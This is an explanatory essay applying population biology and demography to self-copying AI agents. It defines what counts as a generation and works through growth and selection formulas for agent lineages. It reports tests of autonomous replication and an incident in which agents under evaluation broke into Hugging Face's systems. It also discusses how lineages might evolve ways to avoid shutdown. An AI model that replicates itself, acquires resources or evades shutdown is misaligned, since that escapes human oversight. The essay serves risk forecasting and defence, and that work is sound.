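# Generation time in self-copying AI agents: what counts as a generation and how long it takes

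## What a self-copying AI agent consists of and why its generation time matters

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, instructions and memory, which let it act over many steps. In tests, some agents have set up working copies of themselves on other computers. An agent and its descendants form a lineage, much as a bacterium and its descendants do, and a lineage whose members differ in heritable ways can evolve. How fast it could evolve depends partly on its generation time, the average time between successive generations. Biologists have measured generation times for many organisms, but there is no settled figure for self-copying agents, partly because there is no agreement on what counts as a generation. The start of a new copy, an edit to the agent's instructions and a round of further training could each count as one.

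### The parts of an agent, and which of them a copy inherits

The largest part of the agent is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They fill files of gigabytes to terabytes and do nothing until a program loads them. The scaffold is the program that runs the model in a loop, calls tools and stores memory. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the available actions. The model writes its next action, and the scaffold executes it and adds the outcome to the prompt before the next step.

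An agent's identity files are its prompt, instructions and memory notes. Two agents with identical weights and scaffold can behave quite differently if one has instructions to trade cryptocurrency and the other has instructions to answer email. Identity files are usually tiny compared with the weights.

Besides its own files, an agent needs a computer powerful enough to run the model, accounts with any services it uses, and money, its own or someone else's, to keep the computer running. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that an agent on outside hardware either pays for its service or runs where the people paying don't know it is there.

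Definitions of self-replication differ on what counts as part of the agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts, the weights and the harness, which is its term for the scaffold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does not list the prompt separately and adds the runtime environment, the software the model needs to run. The prompt matters more for evolution than the runtime environment does, because it is the easiest part of an agent to change and later copies can inherit the change. The runtime environment is mostly standard software that any copy can reinstall.

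Neither definition lists money or accounts. But when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests for replication abilities, it treated obtaining money or computing power as a separate capability, alongside obtaining the weights and deploying them on a new system.

| Part | What happens when the agent makes a copy |
|---|---|
| Weights | The copy inherits them, by file transfer or by a fresh download of the same public files |
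| Scaffold | The copy inherits it |
| Identity files | The copy inherits them if the parent sends them along |
| Computer | The parent must find another one, or share its own and run slower |
| Accounts | The parent can share a login, but a provider that closes the account then stops both agents |
| Money | The parent can hand some over, and then has less; otherwise the copy must earn its own |

A parent keeps the original when it sends a copy of a file, as with the parts in the top half of the table, but it gives up any money or processor time it passes on, as with those in the bottom half. A parent that gives its copy a starting budget, much as a bird supplies an egg with yolk, may have to wait before it can do so again. How often copies appear could therefore easily depend on the parts that each copy has to find anew, while the inherited parts determine how closely a copy resembles its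 parent.

*Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, refers to the self-reproducing automaton that John von Neumann described in 1948, in which a constructor interprets a description and a separate copier duplicates it without interpreting it. In an agent, the files are the description, the software that loads and runs them is the constructor, and an ordinary file-transfer program is the copier. The agent therefore does not need to understand its own weights to pass them on. Accidental mutation should also be very rare, since standard tools can check that a transferred file matches the original exactly.

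Inheritance can still fail in less obvious ways. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues recorded, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of sending its own. This makes no difference if the model is unmodified. But if fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) had changed the parent's weights, the copy would start with the original weights, and neither it nor its descendants would inherit the change.

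Agents that run on closed models have a bigger problem, because their weights sit on the developer's servers. When Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, they had the agent install the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in place of its own. It produced a working replica in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had a 19% success rate on the same task. The Claude agent's offspring would be a Qwen agent, so from the second generation on, the lineage would copy itself at roughly Qwen's success rate, and Claude's 81% would be of little use in forecasting later generations.

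### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The usual name for the wider ability is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues, then on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, called an AI system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for instance by freelance work or by crime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
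- install its weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The definition does not require an agent to steal its weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left that out on purpose, so that the threshold would still be useful if the weights had already leaked. The definition also sets no time limit. An agent that needed a year to finance one copy would meet it, and so would one that needed an hour, although the two would pose very different problems.

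The 2023 report and the 2025 RepliBench results are both out of date as measurements of capability. In the 2023 report, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude. The agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). For RepliBench, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models of the time and found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly.

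By late 2026, researchers had shown copying from end to end in test environments. Air and colleagues ran a chain in which each replica made the next, three times over, on machines they had deliberately left vulnerable. In October, Zhou and Freeman of the AI company Anthropic reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes in combining them. The simplifications included removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Outside the laboratory, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer. The Independent International Scientific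 Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment, but the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, counts breaking in and breaking out as having already happened, and full escape as hypothetical. As of early December 2026, no public report documents a self-sustaining population of agents in the wild.

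Many experts doubt that agents would start such a population of their own accord. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents in the summer's incidents did what their training rewarded, inside badly secured test environments. The specialists in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using self-copying agents. These experts may well be right, and that matters for how likely a lineage is to start. It matters less for generation time, which depends on the same transfers, bills and failures when a criminal launches the lineage.

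### When a lineage of agents can evolve

Evolution by natural selection requires more than copying. Biologists commonly give three conditions: the members of a population vary, they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and those differences affect how many offspring they leave.

Exact file copying tends to remove the variation that selection acts on. In the chain that Air and colleagues ran, each replica received the same weights, scaffold and original prompt, so the lineage grew without such variation. Variants, meaning copies with a heritable change, appear when an agent or a person edits the identity files or the scaffold, or fine-tunes the weights. Much of this variation would be directed, because the agent picks a change that it expects to help, whereas a bacterium gets mutations at random.

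Inheritance takes almost no effort with digital files, apart from the failures described above. An agent can also pass on what it learned during its own life. If it spends a week writing notes on which jobs pay well and then sends them to its copy, the copy starts with that knowledge. Bacteria and animals can do something similar only in limited ways.

Variants must also differ in how many working copies they leave, and that difference must come from what they inherited. An agent that makes ten copies because it happened to find a cheap server doesn't meet this condition, since its copies won't inherit its luck. There is some evidence that weights can make a real difference. Air and colleagues got no responding replica in 25 runs with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 16 in 48 runs with Qwen3.6-27B, again leaving out refusals. A developer's training produced that gap, though, and nobody has yet shown a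 lineage of self-copying agents producing one by itself.

When all three conditions hold, the standard mathematics of populations should apply, though the inputs need some care. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) have already derived three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

### From change per generation to change per day

Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

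$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is the selection differential: how far the individuals that reproduce exceed the population's average on some trait, after weighting each by its number of offspring. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of that advantage which the offspring inherit. Their product $R$ is the response to selection, the change in the average from one generation to the next. Nothing in the formula refers to days or years. To get a speed, one has to divide by the generation time $T$:

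$$\text{response per day} = \frac{R}{T} = \frac{h^2 S}{T}$$

Underestimating the generation time by a factor of ten therefore makes predicted evolution ten times too fast, even if the other two quantities are measured accurately.

Take an invented population of agents that succeed in 20% of their attempts to copy themselves. The agents that leave copies average 22%, so $S$ is 2 percentage points. Most of their advantage is luck and the copies inherit a quarter of it, so $R$ is half a point per generation. Now a forecaster times the copying procedure, finds that it takes 6 hours, and uses 6 hours as the generation time. In fact the agents spend most of their time earning the money for the next computer, and the average time between generations is 3 days. Over 30 days the forecaster expects 120 generations and a rise from 20% to 80%. The population goes through 10 generations and reaches 25%.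 (Both figures assume that the response stays the same in each generation, which it would hardly do all the way to 80%.)

The same mistake causes a far larger error in the population size, because the number of generations is an exponent in that calculation. If every agent made two working copies and then shut down, one agent would become 1,024 after ten generations and about 10³⁶ after 120, which is more than any stock of computers could run.

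A measured growth rate does not determine the generation time either. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a population of small models spreading across cheap household devices might double within days. Suppose the doubling time were exactly 3 days. Each agent could make two copies and stop running after 3 days, or make four copies and stop after 6. Both populations would grow at the same rate, but the first would go through twice as many generations in a month. If the response to selection per generation were the same, the first would also evolve twice as fast.

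That last proviso matters a lot because $R$ and $T$ are not independent. Good variants take time to outperform bad ones. If agents copy themselves every 6 hours but a change in their instructions takes a week to result in more money or fewer shutdowns, then $S$ for that trait is close to zero in most generations, and the many quick generations produce very little adaptation. The shortest measurable interval between an agent and its copy is therefore a poor guide to how fast the lineage would adapt. Estimating that speed also requires the selection cycle, which is the time from when a variant is made to when its success or failure has changed what gets copied.

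## Which events count as a generation

When a mouse gives birth, new individuals appear, each with a new combination of genes, and natural selection starts to act on them straight away. Because these events happen together, biologists who study mice rarely need to ask which one makes a generation. In AI agents, they can happen separately. An agent can start fifty copies with the same instructions it has, or repeatedly rewrite its own instructions without starting a copy. It can also spend days on fine-tuning and produce new weights that no agent ever runs.

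Recent papers use the word "generation" for copying, for editing and for training, which makes their counts hard to compare. Three questions help to sort the events out:

- Does a new individual appear? An individual here is a separately running agent that could make copies of its own and could keep running if its parent stopped.
- Can a heritable difference arise, meaning one that later copies would inherit?
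- Does selection act on the result? For that, an agent has to run with it somewhere where inherited features affect how many working copies the agent leaves.

The answers for agents, and for some biological cases that resemble them, are as follows.

| Event | New individual? | New heritable difference? | Does selection act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts an unchanged copy | Yes | No | Yes |
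| A running agent edits its prompt or scaffold | No | Yes, if later copies receive the edited file | Yes, through the agent's survival and its later copies |
| An agent starts a copy with edited files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning produces weights that no agent runs | No | Not yet | No |
| A running agent switches to fine-tuned weights | No | Yes, if later copies receive them | Yes, through the agent's survival and its later copies |
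| A bacterium divides | Yes | Occasionally | Yes |
| An aspen's roots send up a new stem | Depends on the definition | Rarely | Yes |
| A skin cell in an animal mutates | No | No | Only among the body's own cells |
| A living bacterium passes a gene to another | No | Yes, in the recipient | Yes |

### Starting a copy

An unchanged copy counts as a new individual if it can reproduce in turn. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, shows why that condition matters. Hintze bred tiny language models, each of which writes a program that trains its offspring. In one experiment, Hintze chose parents in proportion to how little compute they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring could also reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its offspring used very little compute, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not replicate, and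 the population died out in generation 18. Counting offspring alone would have made the population appear to be thriving.

An unchanged copy has nothing new to inherit. Most bacterial divisions also produce two cells with no new mutation, yet biologists count each division as a generation. That count is useful because many mutations arise while a cell copies its DNA, so the number of divisions is a fair guide to how much variation a population receives. Exact file copying has practically no chance of introducing a change, so a lineage of agents could go through a thousand copies and have no more variation than it started with.

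Hintze therefore describes the exact copying of weights as replication that cannot evolve. A population can also evolve into this state. In another of Hintze's experiments, the models passed on their weights through a copying program that randomly changed a few of the weights. Of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, 12 lost the ability to mutate, and for 20 generations every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. Models that had stopped mutating took over because none of their children had a fatal mutation.

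Clonal plants also produce new individuals without producing new sets of genes. Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks that grew from one root system. Botanists call each trunk a ramet and the whole clone a genet. Trunks continually appear and die, but the genet grew from a single seed thousands of years ago. Unchanged copies of an agent are like the trunks. Counting them is very useful for measuring how far the agent has spread, but of little use for measuring how far it has adapted.

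Trunks that share a root system can die together, and so can copies of an agent. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds its model around this risk, since agents of one lineage may share weights and infrastructure, and a single failure can affect them all. Whether Pando, an aspen with 47,000 trunks on one root system, counts as one individual or 47,000 depends on the purpose of the count. *The Artificial Self* (2026) similarly warns that human ideas of self and identity often fit AI systems badly.

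Selection acts even when every copy is identical to its parent. If agents with one set of instructions start more working copies than agents with another set, the first set becomes more common.

### Editing a prompt or scaffold

When a running agent rewrites its own prompt, the number of agents stays the same. The edit resembles a mutation in one cell of a body, and whether it is passed on depends on where it occurs. A mutation in an animal's skin cell dies with the animal, because skin cells don't produce eggs or sperm. Plants separate body cells from reproductive cells less strictly. The navel orange began as a mutation in one branch of a tree, and growers have propagated it by grafting ever since.

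For an agent, the corresponding question is whether the next copy includes the edited file. *Code Is the Body* (2026), a proposal for user-owned agents, separates an agent's "body", which descendants build on, from its private state, which stays with one instance. The body consists of code, tools, skills, policies and tests. The prototype has a lineage of three steps, from Lucy to Adam to Seth to Enoch. Its designers count descent by versions of the body and can replace the underlying model without starting a new lineage. An agent can pass a useful trick to its descendants by saving it among its skills, but not by keeping it only in its private notes.

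Selection can act on an edit before the agent has any offspring, since a bad edit may leave the agent without money or lead someone to shut it down. But selection also requires other agents without the edit. If a lone agent overwrites its only prompt, the new version replaces the old one whether or not it is better.

Bacteria can also acquire genes without dividing. A plasmid, a small loop of DNA, can pass from one living cell to another and bring antibiotic resistance with it. The recipient's daughters will usually be resistant too, but the transfer adds no cells, and microbiologists don't count it as a generation. Running agents can share an improved prompt or an adapter in much the same way, and it can travel faster. One agent could send an edit to a thousand others within minutes, so a change could take over a population without any agent copying itself.

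Some research systems already draw on several agents' histories to improve an agent. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, a method in which a small group of parents shares task records and past self-modifications when proposing improvements. The paper's own method compares the histories of all available variants. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents as treating the group as the unit that evolves. An agent in such a system may get its weights from one source and the ideas in its instructions from several others, so it has no single line of descent. Biologists who study bacteria handle the same problem by drawing separate family trees for separate genes, and one could draw a separate tree for each of an agent's files.

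### Fine-tuning

Whether a fine-tuning run counts as a generation depends on what the agent does with the new weights. If no agent runs them, selection cannot act on them. If the agent loads them in place of its old ones, the run is a large edit to an existing agent, and it is heritable only if later copies receive the new weights. If the agent keeps its old weights and starts a second agent on the new ones, the second agent is a new individual with a heritable difference from its parent, and selection can act on that difference.

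Agents probably come closest to an animal birth when a model copies its weights, then fine-tunes the copy on a collection of texts that is also inherited and varied. Hintze lists this among the ways a language model could reproduce, but did not test it and knew of no system that inherits, mutates and selects such a collection. Hintze would call the process "Lamarckian self-modification", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, and would not count it as Darwinian evolution. The label doesn't affect the count of generations, which depends on whether a new agent starts with the changed weights.

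### Agents that copy only their identity files

So far a copy has meant the weights, the scaffold and the identity files together. In early 2026 another possibility attracted attention under the name *personality self-replicators*. Agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold, differ from one another mainly in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent can copy itself by sending only these files, because anyone can download the scaffold and the agent can rent a model from a company over the internet. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the text files. Black and colleagues had already considered this kind of copying for RepliBench in 2025, under the name "API only".

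If the argument is right, agents could start to spread with less ability than full self-replication requires, and they could mutate very easily, since adding a line to a text file is enough. The rented model would also be part of the environment rather than the individual, much as a host cell's machinery is for a virus. If the company updates its model, every agent that rents it may behave differently the next day, although none has made an edit or started a copy.

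Critics doubted that self-copying agents could keep themselves going. An effective agent needed an expensive model, and there seemed to be little money it could get. The OpenClaw agents of the time tended to stop and ask for permission, and many agents failed at routine tasks such as registering for online services. The few companies whose models were good enough could also cut the agents off. People who worried about these agents largely accepted that this was true of the first wave. Many extinct lineages also show that the ability to mutate and spread doesn't guarantee success. The objections about ability and dependence on those companies have since weakened, because an open model in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests could copy itself, including its weights.

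Another objection is that an agent's 50 kilobytes of text hold only a small part of what determines its behavior, because the model's training fixes much of its character and a prompt can vary that character only within limits. Edits to the text would then not change a lineage very much. This seems right for a lineage that stays with one model. But such an agent can switch models about as easily as it can rewrite its prompt, and its copies can inherit the setting that names the model.

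Some participants in the debate expected these agents to identify changes that would help them operate better and then start a copy with those changes. If that became the usual pattern, each copy would carry a heritable difference, and counting copies would be the same as counting variants. Nobody has yet shown that this would become the usual pattern, and an agent whose current instructions work well has a good reason to copy them exactly.

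### What recent authors count

In much of the research on self-improving agents, a generation is one round of a search that a person has set up. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares four such methods, all of which keep the model's weights frozen. In each generation, the method picks an existing agent as the parent and proposes changes to its prompts, skills or code. Generation 0 is the unedited original, and the agents finally chosen came from generations ranging from 1 to 20. The parent can be any eligible earlier agent, so an agent from generation 20 may be only a few edits away from the original. A higher generation number also doesn't mean more progress. One method gained 5.4 percentage points in reliability on banking tasks with an agent from generation 2, and 2.1 points on coding tasks with an agent from generation 20.

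The generation number can also be too low. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), a paper on agents that write computer-checked proofs, an accepted child can become a parent immediately, so a single generation can contain a child, a grandchild and a great-grandchild.

*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) uses the term "rounds" instead, which is clearer. Rounds can be short. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, a run of 15 iterations took 10 to 15 hours, or 40 to 60 minutes per iteration. But that search ran on hardware someone else had already paid for, so its pace has little bearing on how long an independent agent would need to set up a copy.

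In *DARWIN* (2026), by contrast, a generation includes several events. Language models rewrite the training code of each offspring, the offspring train and take a benchmark test, and a central controller keeps the best performers for the next generation. Variation, birth and selection occur together, as they do in mice, but only because the controller coordinates them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats them separately. Four of its five types of self-changing agent concern changes to the parts of a single agent, and the fifth concerns a population.

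Lo and Zhao, both at MIT, use two different units in papers dated two days apart. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) equates a generation with a "model or agent improvement cycle", and variants with offspring. In the version of their model where agents direct their own evolution, a cycle consists of making several variants, testing them, keeping the best and learning further from there. One agent could do all of this without starting a lasting copy. The cycle also has no fixed length, because an agent that tests its variants one at a time takes longer the more variants it makes.

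In their paper on coevolution, Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting "months to a year". They define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model counts as several individuals. These definitions suit the model families of AI companies much better than agents that copy themselves.

The choice of unit affects Lo and Zhao's results. In one of their examples, agents that help humans leave 5% fewer offspring per cycle than agents that don't. After 50 cycles, which they count as one human generation in this example, the ratio of helpful agents to others has fallen to about 8% of its starting value. They allow for 25 to 120 cycles per human generation. If the disadvantage stayed at 5% per cycle, the ratio would fall to 28% of its starting value after 25 cycles and to 0.2% after 120. They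 acknowledge in a footnote that their upper limit on how much helpful behaviour selection can sustain also depends on how one defines a generation.

Hintze defines a generation as a single step from parent to offspring, which is the closest of the definitions to the biological one. The step can be a file copy or a training run, so its length varies enormously. At the long end, a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about two days on a rented processor to train one child, and the child recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over chance on standard tests.

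Even with this careful unit, the number of generations is a poor measure of how much evolution has occurred. Hintze followed a population of 100 tiny models for 16 generations, during which the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the rise. Both had appeared by generation 3, and the later generations mostly spread them.

### A week in one lineage

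The count depends heavily on which events are included. Suppose that in the 168 hours after a founder agent starts, it and its descendants start 40 copies, make 6 edits to their prompts or scaffolds and complete 1 fine-tuning run. That is an average of one copy every 4.2 hours, but 4.2 hours is not the generation time, because many lineages are producing copies at once. Similarly, a town with many families can have a birth every four hours, even though a human generation is far longer.

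To count generations, one has to follow a single line of descent, from the founder to one particular agent that is still running at the end of the week. The line might look like this:

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The founder starts |
| 24 | The founder starts copy A |
| 48 | Copy A edits its prompt so that it asks clients to pay in advance |
| 60 | Copy A starts copy B |
| 84 | Copy B starts copy C with a shorter prompt |
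| 110 | Copy C finishes a fine-tuning run and loads the new weights |
| 120 | Copy C starts copy D |
| 132 | Copy D edits its scaffold to retry failed jobs |
| 150 | Copy D starts copy E |

The line has gone through 5 generations in 150 hours if each copy counts as a generation, or one every 30 hours. That is about seven times the figure from the simple division. If each edit counts, it has gone through 3 generations in 132 hours, or one every 44 hours. If each fine-tuning run counts, it has gone through only 1, which is too few to give an average interval. The other 35 copies and 3 edits happened on side branches. A different line would give different numbers. For example, an agent that the founder started on Saturday is only one generation from the founder. A figure for the whole lineage therefore requires the averaging formulas of demography.

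None of these counts measures how much selection has taken place. Suppose agents whose new prompt tells them to ask for payment in advance run out of money less often. By hour 144, they have started clearly more copies per agent than their relatives with the old prompt, and most new copies carry the new prompt. The selection cycle for that edit lasted 96 hours, from hour 48 to hour 144. After 5 generations of copying, the line's other three heritable changes (the shorter prompt, the new weights and the scaffold change) are still too recent for selection to have had a visible effect on them.

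### Copy interval and selection cycle

The copy interval and the selection cycle should be reported separately, and each claim should state which one it depends on. Claims about the number of agents depend on the copy interval. A company estimating how long it has before ten rogue agents become a thousand needs to know how soon each agent starts its copies and how often agents fail, but it hardly matters whether the copies differ. Comparisons with how fast bacteria divide also depend on the copy interval, at least when the subject is growth.

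Claims about adaptation should be based on the selection cycle. If the company has closed the accounts the agents use and wants to know how soon the lineage could evolve a way to do without them, the answer depends on how quickly useful changes prove beneficial and spread. It also depends on the number of edits and fine-tuning runs, because these supply the changes, but an edit or run counts as a generation of agents only if a new agent starts with the result.

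The selection cycle and the copy interval are not interchangeable, because the selection cycle can be far longer than the copy interval or shorter. For example, an agent might test ten versions of its prompt against one another in an hour, keep the best one and not start its next copy until a month later. A statement such as "these agents go through six generations a day" is therefore usable only if the writer specifies whether six copies started one after another or six rounds of selection finished.

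## Generation time in populations that overlap and do not age

The average of 30 hours per copy in the example lineage describes only one line of descent. Averaging over all the lines is hard because an agent can still be making copies when its great-grandchildren are making theirs, so the agents running at any moment belong to many generations. Demographers have three standard definitions of average generation time. These give the same value when all parents reproduce at the same age, as in a population of annual plants, but in a growing population of agents they can easily differ by a factor of five.

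The calculations below count each new copy as a generation and treat the parent as the same individual after copying. They also assume that agents don't age, meaning that every running agent has the same birth rate $b$ and death rate $d$ however long it has run. This is a simplification, since an agent might earn more with experience or attract more attention the longer it runs. But files don't wear out as bodies do, so constant rates are a more natural starting point for software than for animals. The main example uses invented rates of $b = 1$ and $d = 0.2$ per day. On average, each agent then starts one copy a day and runs for $1/d = 5$ days.

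### The Euler-Lotka equation

All three definitions build on an equation that Leonhard Euler found in a special form in 1760 and Alfred Lotka generalized in 1911. In the notation of *Temporal invariance of evolutionary entropy and comparative demographic analysis* (2026), it is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-ra}\, l(a)\, m(a)\, da = 1$$

Here $l(a)$ is the chance that an agent is still running at age $a$, $m(a)$ is the rate at which agents of that age start copies, and $r$ is the growth rate of the population.

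*How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) derives the equation from two observations. Every copy that starts now has a parent of some age, so adding up the copies made by parents of all ages gives all the copies starting now. Because the population is growing, the number of agents that started $a$ days ago is only $e^{-ra}$ times the number starting now. If the population grows at $r = 0.8$ per day, then for every 100 agents starting now, about 45 started at this time yesterday, and about 37 of those are still running. The equation sets the total number of copies being made by survivors of all ages equal to the number of agents starting now.

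For agents that don't age, $l(a) = e^{-da}$ and $m(a) = b$, so the integral is easy:

$$\int_0^\infty b\, e^{-(r+d)a}\, da = \frac{b}{r+d} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = b - d$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.8 per day and the doubling time is $\ln 2 / 0.8$, or 0.87 days. The same integral without the factor $e^{-ra}$ gives $R_0 = b/d = 5$, the number of copies an agent makes in its lifetime.

$R_0$ alone does not determine how fast a population grows. *Evolutionary Entropy Shapes Reproductive Lifespan in Age-Structured Populations* (2026) points out that early and delayed reproduction can give the same $R_0$ but different growth rates and generation times. An agent that makes one copy every ten days and runs for fifty days also has an $R_0$ of 5, but its population grows only a tenth as fast.

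### Three definitions of generation time

Caswell, de Vries and colleagues (2018), in *Age × stage‐classified demographic analysis*, set out the three definitions side by side. One is the time the population takes to grow by a factor of $R_0$, which can be called the $R_0$ time. Since the population grows by $e^{rt}$ in a time $t$, this is

$$T_{R_0} = \frac{\ln R_0}{r} = \frac{\ln(b/d)}{b-d}$$

With an $R_0$ of 5 and a growth rate of 0.8 per day, it comes to about 2.0 days.

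Another is the mean parental age: the average age of the parents of all the copies starting at one moment, once the mix of ages in the population has settled down. The terms inside the Euler-Lotka integral are the shares of new copies that come from parents of each age, so the average is

$$A = \int_0^\infty a\, e^{-ra}\, l(a)\, m(a)\, da = \int_0^\infty a\, b\, e^{-ba}\, da = \frac{1}{b}$$

or 1 day. The parents are this young because the population is growing fast and most of its members started recently.

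The remaining definition follows a cohort, a group of agents that start together, until the last of them stops. The cohort mean is the average age at which they make their copies:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\int_0^\infty a\, l(a)\, m(a)\, da}{\int_0^\infty l(a)\, m(a)\, da} = \frac{b/d^2}{b/d} = \frac{1}{d}$$

or 5 days. It may seem odd that agents with an average life of 5 days make their copies at an average age of 5 days, and not 2.5. The reason is that lifetimes vary so much. The 37% of agents that run for more than 5 days make 74% of the copies, many of them late in life.

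The mean parental age and the cohort mean are both averages of the copy interval and differ only in which copies they include. The mean parental age includes the copies starting at one moment, while the cohort mean includes all the copies that one cohort will ever make.

In a growing population, the $R_0$ time always lies between the mean parental age and the cohort mean, or equals both if all copy intervals are the same. Wallinga and Lipsitch show that it can't exceed the cohort mean. *The two-clock problem in population dynamics* (Öcal and Stumpf, 2025) shows that it can't be less than the average generation length along surviving lines of descent, which is the mean parental age. In a shrinking population the order reverses. If $b$ were 0.2 and $d$ were 0.4 per day, the mean parental age would be 5 days and the cohort mean 2.5 days. The same problem arises in conservation biology, where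 Staerk et al. (2019) found that a measure of generation time that ignores population growth tends to be too long for increasing populations and too short for decreasing ones.

### Agents that rarely stop, and computers that run out

Some populations of agents might have very few deaths. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) recorded exponential growth with minimal mortality over 200 steps in a simulated world with plentiful resources. If the death rate in the example fell from 0.2 to 0.01 per day, the cohort mean would rise from 5 to 100 days and the $R_0$ time from 2.0 to 4.7 days, while the mean parental age would still be 1 day. As $d$ approaches zero, the cohort mean and the $R_0$ time grow without limit, but the $R_0$ time grows by only about 2.3 days each time $d$ falls by a factor of ten.

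The cohort mean is so long because an agent that never stops keeps making copies forever. But in a population that doubles in less than a day, the copies an agent makes in its third month hardly matter, because its early descendants vastly outnumber them by then. The mean parental age gives those late copies almost no weight.

No population can keep doubling daily for long. Once agents occupy every computer they can reach, a copy can start only when another agent stops, and $b$ falls until it equals $d$. $R_0$ is then 1 and the growth rate is zero. The formula for the $R_0$ time becomes zero divided by zero, but its value approaches $1/d$ as $b$ approaches $d$. All three definitions then give a generation time equal to the mean lifetime, which is 5 days in the example.

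*Emergent multicellular life cycles in filamentous bacteria owing to density-dependent population dynamics* (Rossetti, Filippini and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern in a model of bacteria. As cells fill the available space, births become rarer and deaths more common until the two rates are equal, at a value called the turnover. Populations with different turnovers followed the same growth curve and had the same doubling time, but once the space was full, those with higher turnover had shorter generations. By the paper's formula, a generation lasts 999 time steps if the turnover is 0.001 per step and 9 steps if it is 0.1.

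Removing agents from a full set of computers can therefore shorten the generation time. If shutdowns rise from 0.2 to 0.5 per agent per day and other agents refill the freed machines, the generation time falls from 5 days to 2. The population is no larger, but it goes through more generations, and any variant that avoids shutdown has a bigger advantage than before. Also blocking new copies from the freed machines would prevent this.

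### A delay before a copy can copy itself

A new agent can't usually copy itself at once. It may have to load its model, find another computer and earn some money first. Suppose this takes half a day, during which the agent faces the usual risk of shutdown, and that it then starts copies at the usual rate of one per day. With a delay $s$, the Euler-Lotka integral begins at age $s$ instead of zero:

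$$\int_s^\infty b\, e^{-(r+d)a}\, da = \frac{b\, e^{-(r+d)s}}{r+d} = 1$$

With $s = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $d = 0.2$, this becomes $e^{-(r+0.2)/2} = r + 0.2$. Trying values on a calculator gives $r + 0.2 \approx 0.70$, so the growth rate is about 0.50 per day.

The delay only slightly reduces the number of copies an agent makes, $R_0$, from 5 to about 4.5, because one agent in ten stops before it is ready. But the growth rate falls by more than a third and the doubling time rises from 0.87 to 1.4 days. Ten days after a single founder starts, the expected number of agents is about 114, compared with nearly 3,000 without the delay.

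The mean parental age becomes

$$A = s + \frac{1}{r+d} \approx 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 \text{ days}$$

The half-day set-up delay adds 0.9 days to the generation time. The additional 0.4 days come from slower growth, which leaves the population with a larger share of older agents. A forecaster who added only the set-up time to the old figure would get 1.5 days and expect too many generations.

### Counting both products of a copying event as new

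When a bacterium divides, neither of the resulting cells is obviously the parent, so microbiologists usually count both as new. This is why the Euler-Lotka equation for dividing cells in *Generalization of Powell's results to population out of steady state* (2022) has a factor of 2. One could also count both agents as new after a copying event, especially as a parent and its unchanged copy are identical. In *A General Formula for the Generation Time*, Bienvenu, Demetrius and Legendre (2013) allow either both products of fission or only one to be counted as new, depending on the biological question. Öcal and Stumpf treat a surviving mother squirrel as one of her own offspring in a model of repeated breeding.

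Counting both the parent and the copy as new after each copying event, instead of only the copy, doubles the number of generations on average. If we trace the ancestry of a randomly chosen running agent, the ancestor at each copying event is equally likely to be the parent or the new copy. When both count as new, every event adds a generation, but when only the copy does, about half of the events add none because the line stays with the same agent.

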